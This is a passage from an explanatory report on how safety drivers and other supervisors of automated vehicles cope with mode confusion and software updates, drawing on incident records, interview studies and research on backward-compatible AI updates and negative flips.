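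A similar fault later appeared in a Level 2 bus operating under a driver's supervision in Hachioji, in western Tokyo. In August 2025 the bus swerved left into a roadside tree, slightly injuring three passengers. The Machine Record's *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents, gives the city government's explanation. The software had read a target position from 22 seconds earlier and tried to steer back to it. The bus had a limiter to prevent sharp steering, but at about 20 km/h it was going too slowly for the limiter to act. The city traced the flaw to the system's original development, so a supervisor could have ridden in the bus for months without seeing it.

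It can be hard to establish after an incident which mode the vehicle was in. When another Tokyo shuttle hit a kerb in February 2026, the city could not say whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. Without a record of the mode, an investigator cannot distinguish mode confusion from an outdated mental model.

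### Takeovers that ended in a collision

Taking over early from a car that has not braked is usually safe, if unnecessary, but one takeover in Mountain View, California, on 19 October 2018 ended in a collision. Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) describes a test car driving itself at about 34 km/h when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 45 km/h had just entered that lane to overtake. The two collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

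In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that the system had been tracking both the other car and the motorcycle. The test driver had not seen the motorcyclist, but in Waymo's simulation the software slowed the test vehicle, shifted it slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

This error is hard to classify. The driver presumably knew that the car was driving itself, since he took over from it. He may have expected the software to respond badly, or he may have reacted to the other car before thinking about the software at all, but Waymo did not report which. All of the evidence, including the simulation, comes from Waymo, which had an interest in showing that its software would have done better than its driver. The basic facts are less doubtful, because the company was admitting that its own employee had caused an injury.

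The official form for this collision records "Conventional Mode" because the driver had switched off the automation before the impact. A count of crashes in autonomous mode would therefore exclude it, even though the collision began with a handover.

In April 2026, an autonomous village bus in Yahiko, Japan, mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians after its operator switched to manual driving. According to OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, the operator switched after the system detected people ahead. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* summarises press coverage of a review committee's draft report from November. The committee criticised insufficient training in manual intervention, a vague division of roles between the village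 and its contractor, and a culture that put showing results ahead of safety. These findings suggest that the operator handled the bus poorly after taking over, rather than mistaking which mode it was in.

Braking carries some risk too. In Gothenburg in May 2026, an automated bus was about an hour into its first day with passengers when an oncoming tour bus came close to the centre line. According to The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg*, the safety driver pressed the brake lightly to reduce speed, and the automated system then braked hard from 27 km/h to a stop. A tram 12 m behind ran into the bus at about 22 km/h, causing no serious injuries. The operator's internal investigation concluded that the tram had probably been too close, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. A safety driver therefore has to predict both when and how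 sharply the system will brake, and a software update can change either.

### What the guidance asks of companies

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives the most explicit guidance on updates, calling for briefings at least daily. Its guidance is voluntary, as are SAE International's J3018 and the British Standards Institution's PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in automated vehicle trials.

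California goes further and makes training a legal condition of testing with a driver on board. Companies must teach test drivers what the system can and cannot do. The 2018 version of the rule also links this training to the driver's experience and the system's technical maturity. A company could take that as a reason to retrain drivers after a major update, but a general duty to train is weaker than a duty to brief drivers on every release.

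A briefing may not be enough. In Volvo's track experiments, instructors told drivers that the car would not avoid objects, and about a quarter still hit one. The consortium's scripted exercises on a closed course are more promising. If a company reran the same scene whenever an update moved the braking point, drivers could experience later braking on the course before they encountered a real pedestrian.

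### How drivers learn about a new version

Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight Chinese companies in 2022 for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Most had at least a year in the job, and on average they had driven professionally for 6.8 years. All had supervised Level 3 or Level 4 systems. New recruits went through several weeks or months of lessons, closed-course practice and supervised road driving. The exams could be strict, and one driver said that about half of his group had failed.

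After this period, companies paid much less attention to whether drivers understood the car. Drivers had to form a new mental model with every software update or hardware change, and they had no "standard answer" to check it against. They worked out in traffic what engineers had not told them. One driver said that engineers "usually only give us a rough idea" of a new version's characteristics and did not know when the car might malfunction.

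One of the drivers recalled an engineer saying that a remote repair had fixed the car, but the repair had not worked and the car almost hit an obstacle on the next test. Another recalled a version with "many strange problems" that the engineers could not explain. Engineers in that position could have told drivers which behaviour they had meant to change, but not what else had changed along with it.

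Learning by experience is slow, and one driver needed about a year to get to know the car well. Much of that knowledge will still hold after an update, but the driver has no easy way to tell which parts. Another driver's company had warned that the radar often missed low objects, yet he found the warning hard to act on when one suddenly appeared. He remembered the lesson only after being startled. The Volvo drivers had the same difficulty acting in time on what they knew.

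These interviews are good evidence that some drivers receive thin briefings. They cannot show how often an outdated mental model leads to a late response, because Chu and colleagues did not test what drivers expected before and after an update. Briefing practice also varies between companies. Uber's operators, for example, had a briefing every shift.

### When to take over, and who takes the blame

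Companies also gave different instructions on how long drivers should wait before taking over. One driver's manager wanted him to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Another driver's company asked for fewer takeovers, because when a driver stepped in at once, engineers could not learn how the car would have behaved. Occasionally a driver waited out of curiosity when the road was empty.

Engineers learn the most from a driver who waits to intervene just after an update, when they know least about the new version, but that is also when the driver's mental model is least reliable. In the earlier example at 40 km/h, a driver who waited for the new braking point had only 0.2 seconds to spare. A driver told to be "less sensitive" could use up that margin even if they knew exactly where the car was supposed to brake. A company can collect this information more safely with dummies on a closed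 track.

Drivers told Chu and colleagues that in an emergency they forgot company policy and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 said they preferred to take control in a risky situation, even if the car might be right. This seems to contradict the experiments, in which many people waited for the car to act. Safety drivers are trained and know that the car is unfinished, which may explain some of the difference. But the interviews relied on drivers' own accounts, while the experiments observed behaviour.

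Twenty-four drivers said that supervising took much more attention than driving, but few said that their attention declined over time. City streets kept them busy, and they usually drove for no more than an hour before a break. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may also have been reluctant to admit lapses. Eight said that their companies would punish or even dismiss them for accidents, which gave them a reason to hide lapses.

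Chinese traffic law at the time held the safety driver responsible even for violations that the automated system caused. Companies might refund a fine but could not restore licence points. One driver said that if he took over just before a crash, he might share the blame for causing it, but if he did not, he would have failed to do his job. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

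Blame can also keep useful information from engineers. Safety drivers are well placed to notice that a new version brakes differently, but some kept their guesses to themselves for fear of looking incompetent. One had repeatedly reported a fault at the same junction without seeing it fixed. Others were satisfied when engineers solved a problem they had reported, so a prompt reply might encourage more reports.

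Working conditions on American shuttles create other obstacles. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed and interviewed attendants at a company that runs shuttles in several US cities. Poor seats and constant turning to check the surroundings caused physical strain. The display was so high that attendants had to raise their arms to use it, which made them less accurate. In one city, heavy traffic and frequent manual interventions also tired them mentally. The emergency call button connected them to a support centre overseas instead of the local monitoring team, much as the intercom in Las Vegas had connected the attendant to France eight years earlier.

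### Whether to keep a supervisor on board

In its account of the motorcycle collision, Waymo also made an early case for removing the human driver. Its chief executive wrote that people often have to make split-second decisions with too little context, while the software monitors every direction at once. Removing the safety driver also means that no supervisor can act on an outdated mental model of the car or cancel its braking. Waymo has since begun carrying passengers in robotaxis without a human driver.

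The incidents give the argument some support. In Mountain View and Yahiko the vehicle hit someone while a human was driving it, and in Tokyo the operator had restarted a stationary shuttle. But collision reports leave out the interventions that worked. If a safety driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the software missed, no one files a crash report. To find out whether supervisors do more good than harm, a company would have to simulate what its software would have done after every takeover, including those that ended safely. The simulation of the Mountain View collision covers only one takeover, so it cannot answer that question.

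Before removing the safety driver, a company also has to judge whether its software is ready, and it can be wrong. In December 2021, TuSimple sent a lorry 80 miles through Arizona with nobody on board. According to the Journal's sources, it had planned to complete 500 practice runs first but had done fewer than half. The company said that it had dealt with all legitimate concerns. The Tucson crash happened four months later, in a lorry that still had a crew. Two competitors, Aurora and Embark, had chosen not to run lorries without a crew on public motorways because their technology did not yet meet their own safety standards.

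A good record in driverless service is evidence about the software used and the roads it drove on. Safety has to be assessed again for a substantially new version, a different vehicle or an unfamiliar city, and developers still put people on board to help assess it. The Gothenburg bus had a safety driver, and an automated bus in the Japanese resort of Kinosaki Onsen had two crew members when it opened to the public in November 2026, but both buses still had accidents. The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day* reports that the Kinosaki bus steered away from an oncoming lorry and scraped a wall, though nobody was hurt.

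Remote staff may monitor a vehicle that has nobody on board. Fox and Martelaro observed remote staff who were each monitoring several shuttles, often with more than ten windows open. Critical alerts appeared silently in a single tab, where a busy person could miss them. These workers also need to know what a new software version does, because they have to decide whether a shuttle that has stopped in an unfamiliar place is stuck or is behaving as its engineers now intend.

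## Cars with several levels of automation: knowing which mode is on, 2018 to 2026

A test vehicle is usually driven either by its software or by a person. Some cars on sale have more modes, so within one trip drivers may have to steer, keep a hand on the wheel, only watch the road, or do nothing until the car signals them to take over. Level 2 and Level 3 look alike from the driver's seat because in both the car steers, holds its speed and keeps its distance on the same road. Level 3 is designed to let the driver do things like read email, but if the driver does so at Level 2, nobody is watching the road.

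Having both Level 2 and Level 3 in one car seems to cause errors that Level 2 alone does not. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) summarises a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between the two levels than when it used only Level 2.

### How a BMW 740d signals its modes

At the Dutch research institute TNO, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, tested a BMW 740d to see whether approval authorities could check a car for mode confusion. SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is an engineering standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The BMW has simpler cruise control as well as three modes in which it steers:

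| Mode | What the driver must do | When the car offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted Driving Mode (Level 2) | Hold the wheel and watch the road | Up to 180 or 210 km/h, depending on equipment |
| Assisted Driving Mode Plus (Level 2) | Watch the road; hands may leave the wheel | On motorway-like roads, while a camera sees the driver watching traffic |
| Personal Pilot (Level 3) | Take over when the car asks | In queues on approved motorway sections, below 60 km/h |

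Personal Pilot also needs a dry road, mobile reception, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves, among other things. It can therefore end for reasons the driver cannot see through the windscreen.

The car shows its mode with symbols on the dashboard, simplified symbols in a head-up display, and lights in the steering wheel rim. According to the manual, the rim glows green in both assisted modes. When TNO drove the car near Düsseldorf, the rim lit up only for takeover requests, although the testers had switched on the other lights in the settings.

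The manual also misled the testers into expecting the car to switch to the hands-off mode by itself, because it says that the car offers this mode automatically. The dashboard showed that the mode was ready, and the car switched when the driver let go of the wheel. If a driver lets go before the ready symbol appears, the car stays in a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

To leave Personal Pilot, the driver holds the wheel and presses a button, brakes, accelerates or steers. According to the manual, when the driver has to take over, the car gives an advance warning with a countdown, then two stronger warnings, and finally makes an emergency stop. The testers had to find out by driving that Personal Pilot was followed by manual driving with no assistance.

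In one test, Personal Pilot had been on for a few seconds when the queue ahead sped up and the car told the driver to take over at once. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond because he was touching the wheel too lightly for the sensors to detect his grip. This complied with international rules for these systems, which let the accelerator end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The testers suggested that the car could at least respond to the pedal with a spoken reminder to grip the wheel.

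In another test, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon", without a countdown. The driver took this for an early reminder, but an audible alert and flashing lights soon followed. He was watching the road and responded promptly. Someone reading a phone might have missed the message and noticed only the final alert.

These were test drives by assessors in one car, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Van der Ploeg and colleagues apply the term "mode confusion" broadly, to any mismatch between a driver's mental model and the system. That includes the driver who floored the accelerator. He knew that Personal Pilot was on and that he was supposed to take over, but he was wrong about how the car would respond to the pedal. Kim and colleagues also use a broad definition, so some of the mode confusions that researchers have counted involve drivers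 who knew the mode.

### Drivers who thought the car was steering

The typical mistake in a car with only Level 2 automation is to believe that assistance is on when it is off. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018) filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England, for about 40 minutes each. All had used driver assistance before, and a safety driver sat beside them. The researchers counted five cases of mode confusion, in which four drivers thought that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was engaged when it was not. Some had never engaged it properly, some had misread the display, and others had switched it off by nudging the wheel.

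One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself. With both hands hovering near the wheel, the driver accidentally switched Autopilot off with a small steering movement and did not notice. When the car stayed on the main road, the driver took the wheel and told the others, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

Five confusions in about eight hours of driving may be more than usual. The videos came from another study, in which researchers asked drivers to hand over and take back control at certain points, and each change of mode created an opportunity for confusion. But the drivers were alert and motivated, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.

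Drivers who are watching the road can miss a warning on the display. Eleven of the 12 drivers kept their hands off the wheel for 60 seconds, which triggered a visual warning. One of them was watching the traffic and did not see it, seemed confused when a tone sounded 15 seconds later, and needed the safety driver to explain. In a similar study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), summarised by van der Ploeg and colleagues, drivers often discovered their mistake when a researcher pointed it out or the car did something unexpected. One driver noticed that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing only after realising that the car was not steering itself.

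Experience does not fully prevent these mistakes. Endsley, a human-factors researcher, recorded her own six months with a Model S, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. Banks and colleagues suggested that familiar users still make mistakes probably partly because continual updates subtly change how the system works. They did not test this idea, and some of Endsley's errors seem to have had a simpler cause. The automation lever sat directly below the turn signal, so she sometimes made the car speed up when she meant to change lanes.

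### Sixteen drivers and two displays in Gothenburg

Kim and colleagues studied Level 2 and Level 3 in the same car, taking 16 people onto a Gothenburg highway in September 2022. None worked in the car industry, and all regularly drove with adaptive cruise control. The car, a Volvo XC90, had a real Level 2 system. A researcher hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car for about eight minutes in each direction. Participants learned beforehand what each system did, where it worked and what they still had to do themselves.

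The researchers swapped the display halfway through the drive. One version came from an earlier study in which drivers had misunderstood their responsibilities, and the other was a redesign meant to make them clearer. After the drive, the researchers held half an hour of interviews. The table shows how many times each error occurred.

| What drivers did | Older display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
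| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 |

Five of the 16 drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2. They may have forgotten the instructions, been testing the car or thought they were in Level 3. Kim and colleagues add that a few minutes of Level 3 may have formed a habit that the drivers carried back into Level 2, even if they knew the mode had changed. Such a habit could affect anyone who switches between systems.

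Three drivers did not know which mode they were in after taking over from Level 3. Two expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it switched to manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake may wait for the car to slow for traffic when only the driver can slow it. All three were responding to their first takeover request, so people may learn this rule quickly. In a later survey, however, most drivers expected manual driving after a takeover request, so no single rule will match what everyone assumes. Kim and colleagues recommend that a car at least follow the same rule every time.

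In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) reanalysed the same 16 drives to find out why the errors happened. They compared the videos with what drivers said during the drives and in interviews, and assigned each error one main cause. They counted 64 errors, including 25 cases of mode confusion. They traced 24 of these to a misunderstanding of what each system was for, 10 with the older display and 14 with the redesigned one. Another 37 errors were actions that the situation did not call for, such as trying to start Level 3 in the wrong place. Most of these came from things drivers had read about other cars, habits from their own cars, or general confidence in the technology. One driver, for example, had read about automated driving in cities and thought it worked well there.

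The researchers concluded that preconceptions were a primary cause of error, whichever display the car had. The interviews partly support this, because drivers explained their actions by what they already believed. Thirteen errors came from experience with other systems, mainly adaptive cruise control in the drivers' own cars. A safety driver with an outdated mental model is in a similar position, still expecting the car to behave as it did with last month's software.

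The evidence that displays matter little is weaker. The two papers classified the same drives differently. By the first paper's count, drivers made 31 errors with the older display and 20 with the redesign; by the second's, they made 31 and 33. Kim and colleagues doubted that the display explained the large difference in attempts to start Level 3, because neither version gave better information about when it was available. Tracing mode confusion to a misunderstanding of the system's purpose is also partly circular, because a driver who treats Level 2 as Level 3 has almost by definition misunderstood the purpose of one of them. With 16 drivers and one redesign, the study can show that a better display did not eliminate mode confusion, but not that displays matter little.

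### Owners who do not know what their car has

Some owners do not know that their car has a particular mode. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners and lessees of cars from model year 2021 or later. According to an equipment catalogue, all the models included had adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1% of respondents said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping. Many were sure of their answers, and confidence was slightly higher for lane keeping, which they got wrong more often.

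Owners who were right and confident most often said they had used the function. Those who were wrong and unsure had usually never tried it or had no information about it. Confusing names also made some owners doubt a correct answer. Owners of newer cars were much more accurate. About 61% of owners of 2021 models knew they had lane keeping, compared with over 90% of owners of 2025 models.

Every car in the survey had both functions, so an owner who guessed "yes" was counted as correct. The survey therefore probably understates how many owners are unsure. It also could not identify owners who believe their car has a function it lacks, which is the more dangerous mistake because they may wait for help the car cannot give.

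### Measuring what a driver believes

Mode awareness is a driver's belief about which mode is on, so researchers have to infer it. They use questionnaires, measure how fast and how well drivers take over, track where drivers look, and record signs of stress such as heart rate and sweating. Factors other than mode awareness can affect each measure. For example, tiredness may slow a takeover, and drivers may misread a questionnaire or reconstruct their answers afterwards.

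Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, object to the way many studies treat correct behaviour as proof of mode awareness and incorrect behaviour as proof of confusion. Their example is a driver who texts in Level 2. This driver may believe the car is in Level 3, or may know it is not and choose to answer a spouse anyway. A clearer display might help a driver who is mistaken about the mode, but not one who already knows it. A driver with the wrong mode in mind may also behave correctly, either by luck or because the car's design steers people towards the right action.

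In the Gothenburg drives, researchers treated hands on the wheel in Level 3 as a sign of mode confusion, but a driver who knows the mode and does not trust it would do the same. Mode confusion is even harder to detect from the behaviour of safety drivers, because they should watch the road and stay ready to brake whatever the software is doing. A safety driver with an outdated understanding of the car can therefore look the same as one with a correct understanding until the car fails to slow.

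Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode confusion and recommend combining several. In 2020, Kurpiers and colleagues proposed combining a questionnaire that tests what drivers know about each mode with gaze and driving data that show how they act on that knowledge. Dutch researchers have been working on tools that could be used in a car's approval process. In *Who is driving*, de Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) tried a "freeze probe" at SWOV, stopping a virtual-reality drive without notice and asking participants which mode was on. This measures what participants believe at that point in the drive, but the interruption may change how they behave afterwards. At TNO, Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025) moved a mode-confusion questionnaire from a desktop set-up to a driving simulator, as a step towards using it in real driving.

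The errors a probe can reveal depend on what the researcher asks. Asked which mode is on, a safety driver with an outdated mental model would correctly answer "automated driving". To expose the error, the researcher would have to freeze the scene as the car approached a pedestrian and ask where the car was going to brake.

### What better displays have achieved

The simplest improvement is to display the driver's duty alongside the mode's name. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (2025) reports that a permanent icon or text about holding the wheel helped people understand that Level 2 required it. In the Gothenburg study, drivers also let go of the wheel less often when the display had a large picture of a hand rather than a small icon. But changing the display in the 2025 study did not affect trust, and in Volvo's track experiments every driver who crashed had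 reported high trust in the car. Knowing the rule better may therefore not be enough to make a driver act in time.

Sound does not dependably alert a driver who is watching the road to a mode change, though it is an obvious addition to a visual signal. Kim and colleagues note that drivers in Wilson's study missed an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the visual signal.

Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023), in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, tried to show the mode without making the driver look for it. They lit the whole cabin white for manual driving, amber for assistance and purple for automated driving. Strips of light on the dashboard and wheel shortened as the current mode neared its end, and a timer showed the time left. The picture of the road on the display took on the colour of the next mode. In the lower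 modes, the display also greyed out email and social media to hint that the driver still had to attend to driving.

Eighteen people tried the coloured cabin design in virtual reality. They understood it well and found it easy to use. But they sat in the simulated car without driving it, and the team revised the design between sessions, so the study did not establish whether the coloured cabin prevents more mode errors than an ordinary symbol, or whether drivers stop noticing the colour after a month.

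*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) cites a 2021 review that found conflicting evidence on whether displays improve how drivers handle transitions. Displays are still worth improving, because a driver cannot act on a mode change that the car does not show. But the driver also has to notice the signal, understand it and believe that it calls for action.

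### Showing what the car will do next

A mode display can be accurate and still leave a supervisor with the wrong expectation. In the earlier example at 40 km/h, a purple cabin would indicate the correct mode both before and after the update, but a driver who understood it would still expect braking at 4 s, when it now begins at 2.5 s.

A display of the car's next action could address this. It could mark the person ahead as soon as the car detected them and show where on the road the car planned to start braking. A safety driver with an outdated mental model would then see at 4 s that the car had detected the person and planned to brake later. If the software had missed the person, the driver could tell from the missing mark at 4 s instead of waiting until 2.5 s. After taking a full second to check the display and decide, the driver would still have 0.7 s to spare, compared with 0.2 s for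 someone who waited to see whether the car braked. The same display might have helped the Volvo driver who expected the car to steer around the rubbish bag, by showing that it planned to drive straight on.

There is little direct evidence for this. Novakazi and colleagues mention planned actions among the information that earlier research has proposed showing to drivers. The closest experimental support comes from the coloured-cabin project, where showing the time left in the current mode and which mode came next helped people understand the system without overloading them. But the end of a mode can often be predicted from a map minutes ahead, whereas a plan to brake for a pedestrian can change within a second if the pedestrian changes direction.

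The Tempe crash shows that such a display would need to present the command that actually goes to the brakes. For most of the time that Uber's software was tracking Elaine Herzberg, a display of its plans would have shown no braking for her, which could have warned an operator who was looking. But during the one-second braking delay, a display that took its information from the part of the program that recognised the emergency might have indicated braking that was not happening.

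A display can also falsely reassure a driver. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees a signal that the car has detected someone and assumes it refers to the pedestrian ahead, when the car has detected somebody else. In a crowded street, a driver would have to match each mark on the display to a person, which takes attention away from the road. Projecting the marks onto the windscreen might make this easier, but a driver who relies on them may start checking the marks instead of the street, and a missing mark is easier to overlook than a wrong one.

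Two people in a test car could avoid some of this if one watched the display and the other watched the road. The person at the display could call out as soon as it showed no planned braking for someone in the car's path. The call would have to be short, because at 40 km/h the driver has only 1.7 s to spare when the car passes the old braking point.

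## Research on updates and what supervisors make of them, from 2019

A display of planned braking would show a safety driver that the car now behaves differently, but only once the car was approaching someone. Before releasing an update, developers can also limit the new errors it introduces or prepare drivers for them. Computer scientists have been measuring such errors since 2019, and researchers at the University of Iowa and Toyota have studied how well drivers understand updates to driver-assistance features.

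### How a more accurate AI can make a team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the conference paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about the elderly. Unaware of this, the doctor keeps trusting it on those patients and may treat some of them wrongly.

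To test whether an update could harm a team in this way, the researchers built a game and hired players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Players had to decide whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. The right answers were random, so players could not get better at judging the boxes themselves.

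The game lasted 150 rounds. After the 75th, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but the errors that remained differed between groups. In one group, Marvin still erred on the same kind of box. In another, it erred on only some of those boxes, such as small blue squares. In a third, it erred on some boxes it had previously judged correctly.

Players in the third group did worse than they would have with no update, although their AI had become more accurate. Updates without new errors improved the score. The third group's results recovered once players had learned the new pattern. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that, despite this kind of recovery, people can be harmed while users are still adjusting.

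The payments help explain the result. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and could earn 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better version was worth 15 cents to that player, less than the 16 cents lost by wrongly accepting a single recommendation. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions, but it was only four times the 4-cent reward. The harm of hitting a pedestrian is far more than four times the benefit of one smooth encounter.

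Relearning is probably harder in driving than in the game. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule about visible features, and players found out after each round whether they had chosen well. They also approved each recommendation before it took effect, whereas a safety driver has to interrupt a car that is already moving.

### The compatibility score and what it leaves out

Bansal and colleagues borrowed the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where a new version is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Their score for an AI update is:

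compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. To see what ordinary training produces, the researchers trained one version of a model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using two types of model and three prediction tasks. The second version was better in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores were low:

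| What the model predicted | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict would reoffend | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower would fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient would die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Few car updates are likely to involve a jump as large as 200 to 5,000 examples, so these figures are a poor guide to how many new errors a car update would introduce. They do show that an update can introduce many errors even when it improves overall accuracy.

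Ordinary training takes no account of which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which they called dissonance:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

The ordinary loss measures how wrong the new version is across all the training examples. Dissonance measures the same thing for only the examples that the old version got right. The developer chooses λ, the weight on dissonance. If λ is 0, training works as usual, and if it is 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts double.

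Raising λ made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, avoiding the remaining new errors greatly reduced the new version's accuracy. The researchers also trained the new version to match the old one's predictions, but this worked less well, partly because the old version's confidence was often too high or too low.

They also defined a narrower kind of compatibility, which counts new errors only in cases where the user trusts the AI. If a safety driver always covers the brake at one awkward junction, a new failure there is less dangerous than one on a street where the car has never caused trouble.

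Neither definition would register a change in the braking point if the new version still stopped in time. In the earlier example at 40 km/h, the encounter counts as a success for both versions, although the later braking leaves the driver far less time to spare. A developer could add a second score that counts an encounter as compatible only if the new version starts braking within, say, 0.3 s of the old one. The update in the example would fail that test. The second score would be more useful for deciding what to tell drivers than as a training penalty, which would discourage changes that engineers want to make.

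### An illustration: 1,000 pedestrian encounters

New errors can matter a great deal even when the compatibility score is high. Suppose a test car meets 1,000 pedestrians and version 1 of its software fails in 50 of these encounters. The safety driver knows these failures well and catches 90% of them, so 5 go uncaught. Version 2 fails in only 30 encounters, but 20 of those failures are of a new kind. The driver still catches 9 of the 10 familiar failures but only half of the new ones, so 11 go uncaught.

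| | Version 1 | Version 2, just after the update | Version 2, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Familiar failures the driver misses | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| New failures | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| New failures the driver misses | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total missed | 5 | 11 | 3 |

The software's success rate has risen from 95% to 97%, but the number of failures that nobody catches has more than doubled. Version 1 was right in 950 encounters, and version 2 is also right in 930 of those, so the compatibility score is 930/950, or 0.98. This score is far higher than any in the table of prediction tasks, and it looks reassuring because most encounters are easy for both versions. A safety manager would learn more from the number of new failures and an estimate of how many the drivers will catch.

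The result depends most on the assumption, chosen for the example, that the driver catches only half of the new failures. If the driver caught 80% of them, the driver would miss 5 failures with either version. In Volvo's track experiments, 55 of 76 drivers (72%) avoided an obstacle that the car did not brake for. At that rate, the driver would miss about 6.5 failures with version 2, still more than with version 1. The comparison is rough because those drivers were not trained safety drivers and the obstacles were not pedestrians.

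The effect of an update also depends on how well the driver knew the old version. A driver who caught only 75% of the familiar failures would miss 12.5 with either version, and one who caught fewer would be safer with version 2 from the start. An incompatible update therefore harms a good supervisor's record most, because more of that supervisor's success came from knowing where the old software failed. If there were 8 new failures instead of 20, and the more skilled driver still caught half of them, that driver would miss 5 failures with either version.

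The example assumes that all missed failures are equally serious and that the driver is still as good at catching the familiar ones. The second assumption may be optimistic, because familiar failures are now a fifth as common and people find it hard to stay vigilant when almost nothing goes wrong.

If the driver eventually learns to catch 90% of the new failures as well, version 2 leads to 3 missed failures per 1,000 encounters, compared with 5 for version 1. Suppose this learning takes 1,000 encounters, during which the driver catches only half of the new failures. By then, version 2 has led to 6 more missed failures than version 1 would have. After that, it leads to 2 fewer per 1,000 encounters, so it takes another 3,000 encounters to make up the difference. If the company releases a version with another new kind of failure every 1,000 encounters, its drivers never reach that point.

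The driver in the example also has 20 chances to learn, each involving a real pedestrian. If the failure occurred once in 1,000 encounters, the driver would have one chance in the same period. Preparing drivers before their first shift with the new version avoids this problem, if the preparation works. In the example, raising the initial catch rate from 50% to 80% would be enough to prevent the update from doing harm.

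### New errors after 2019

A new error matters only to people who encounter it. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) imagine an update to skin cancer recognition software that raises overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% for moles on the face. A doctor who specialises in faces would be worse off. The researchers therefore gave extra weight during training to cases from a particular user's history, so that the new version would avoid errors that user was likely to encounter.

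On average, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20%, measured as the area under the curve of one plotted against the other. The benefit varied greatly between users. In one dataset of ten students, it exceeded 300% for one, while three others did slightly worse than with the standard method. The method also requires a user's future cases to resemble past ones.

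A company with test cars could use the same idea by weighting failures more heavily on the routes its safety drivers cover. A separate version for each driver would be a mistake, because engineers would have more versions to test and drivers could no longer swap cars safely. Even weighting by route would lose its value when the fleet moved to a new city.

Researchers who work on image recognition and language models call new errors "negative flips", meaning cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. According to *FlipGuard* (2024), the term comes from a 2021 paper on image classification. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that the new version gets wrong, which equals 1 minus the compatibility score. In the pedestrian example, it is 20/950, or about 2%. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the same idea to language models.

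Several techniques reduce negative flips. One uses the old version to choose among the new version's candidate answers, and another combines the predictions of both versions.

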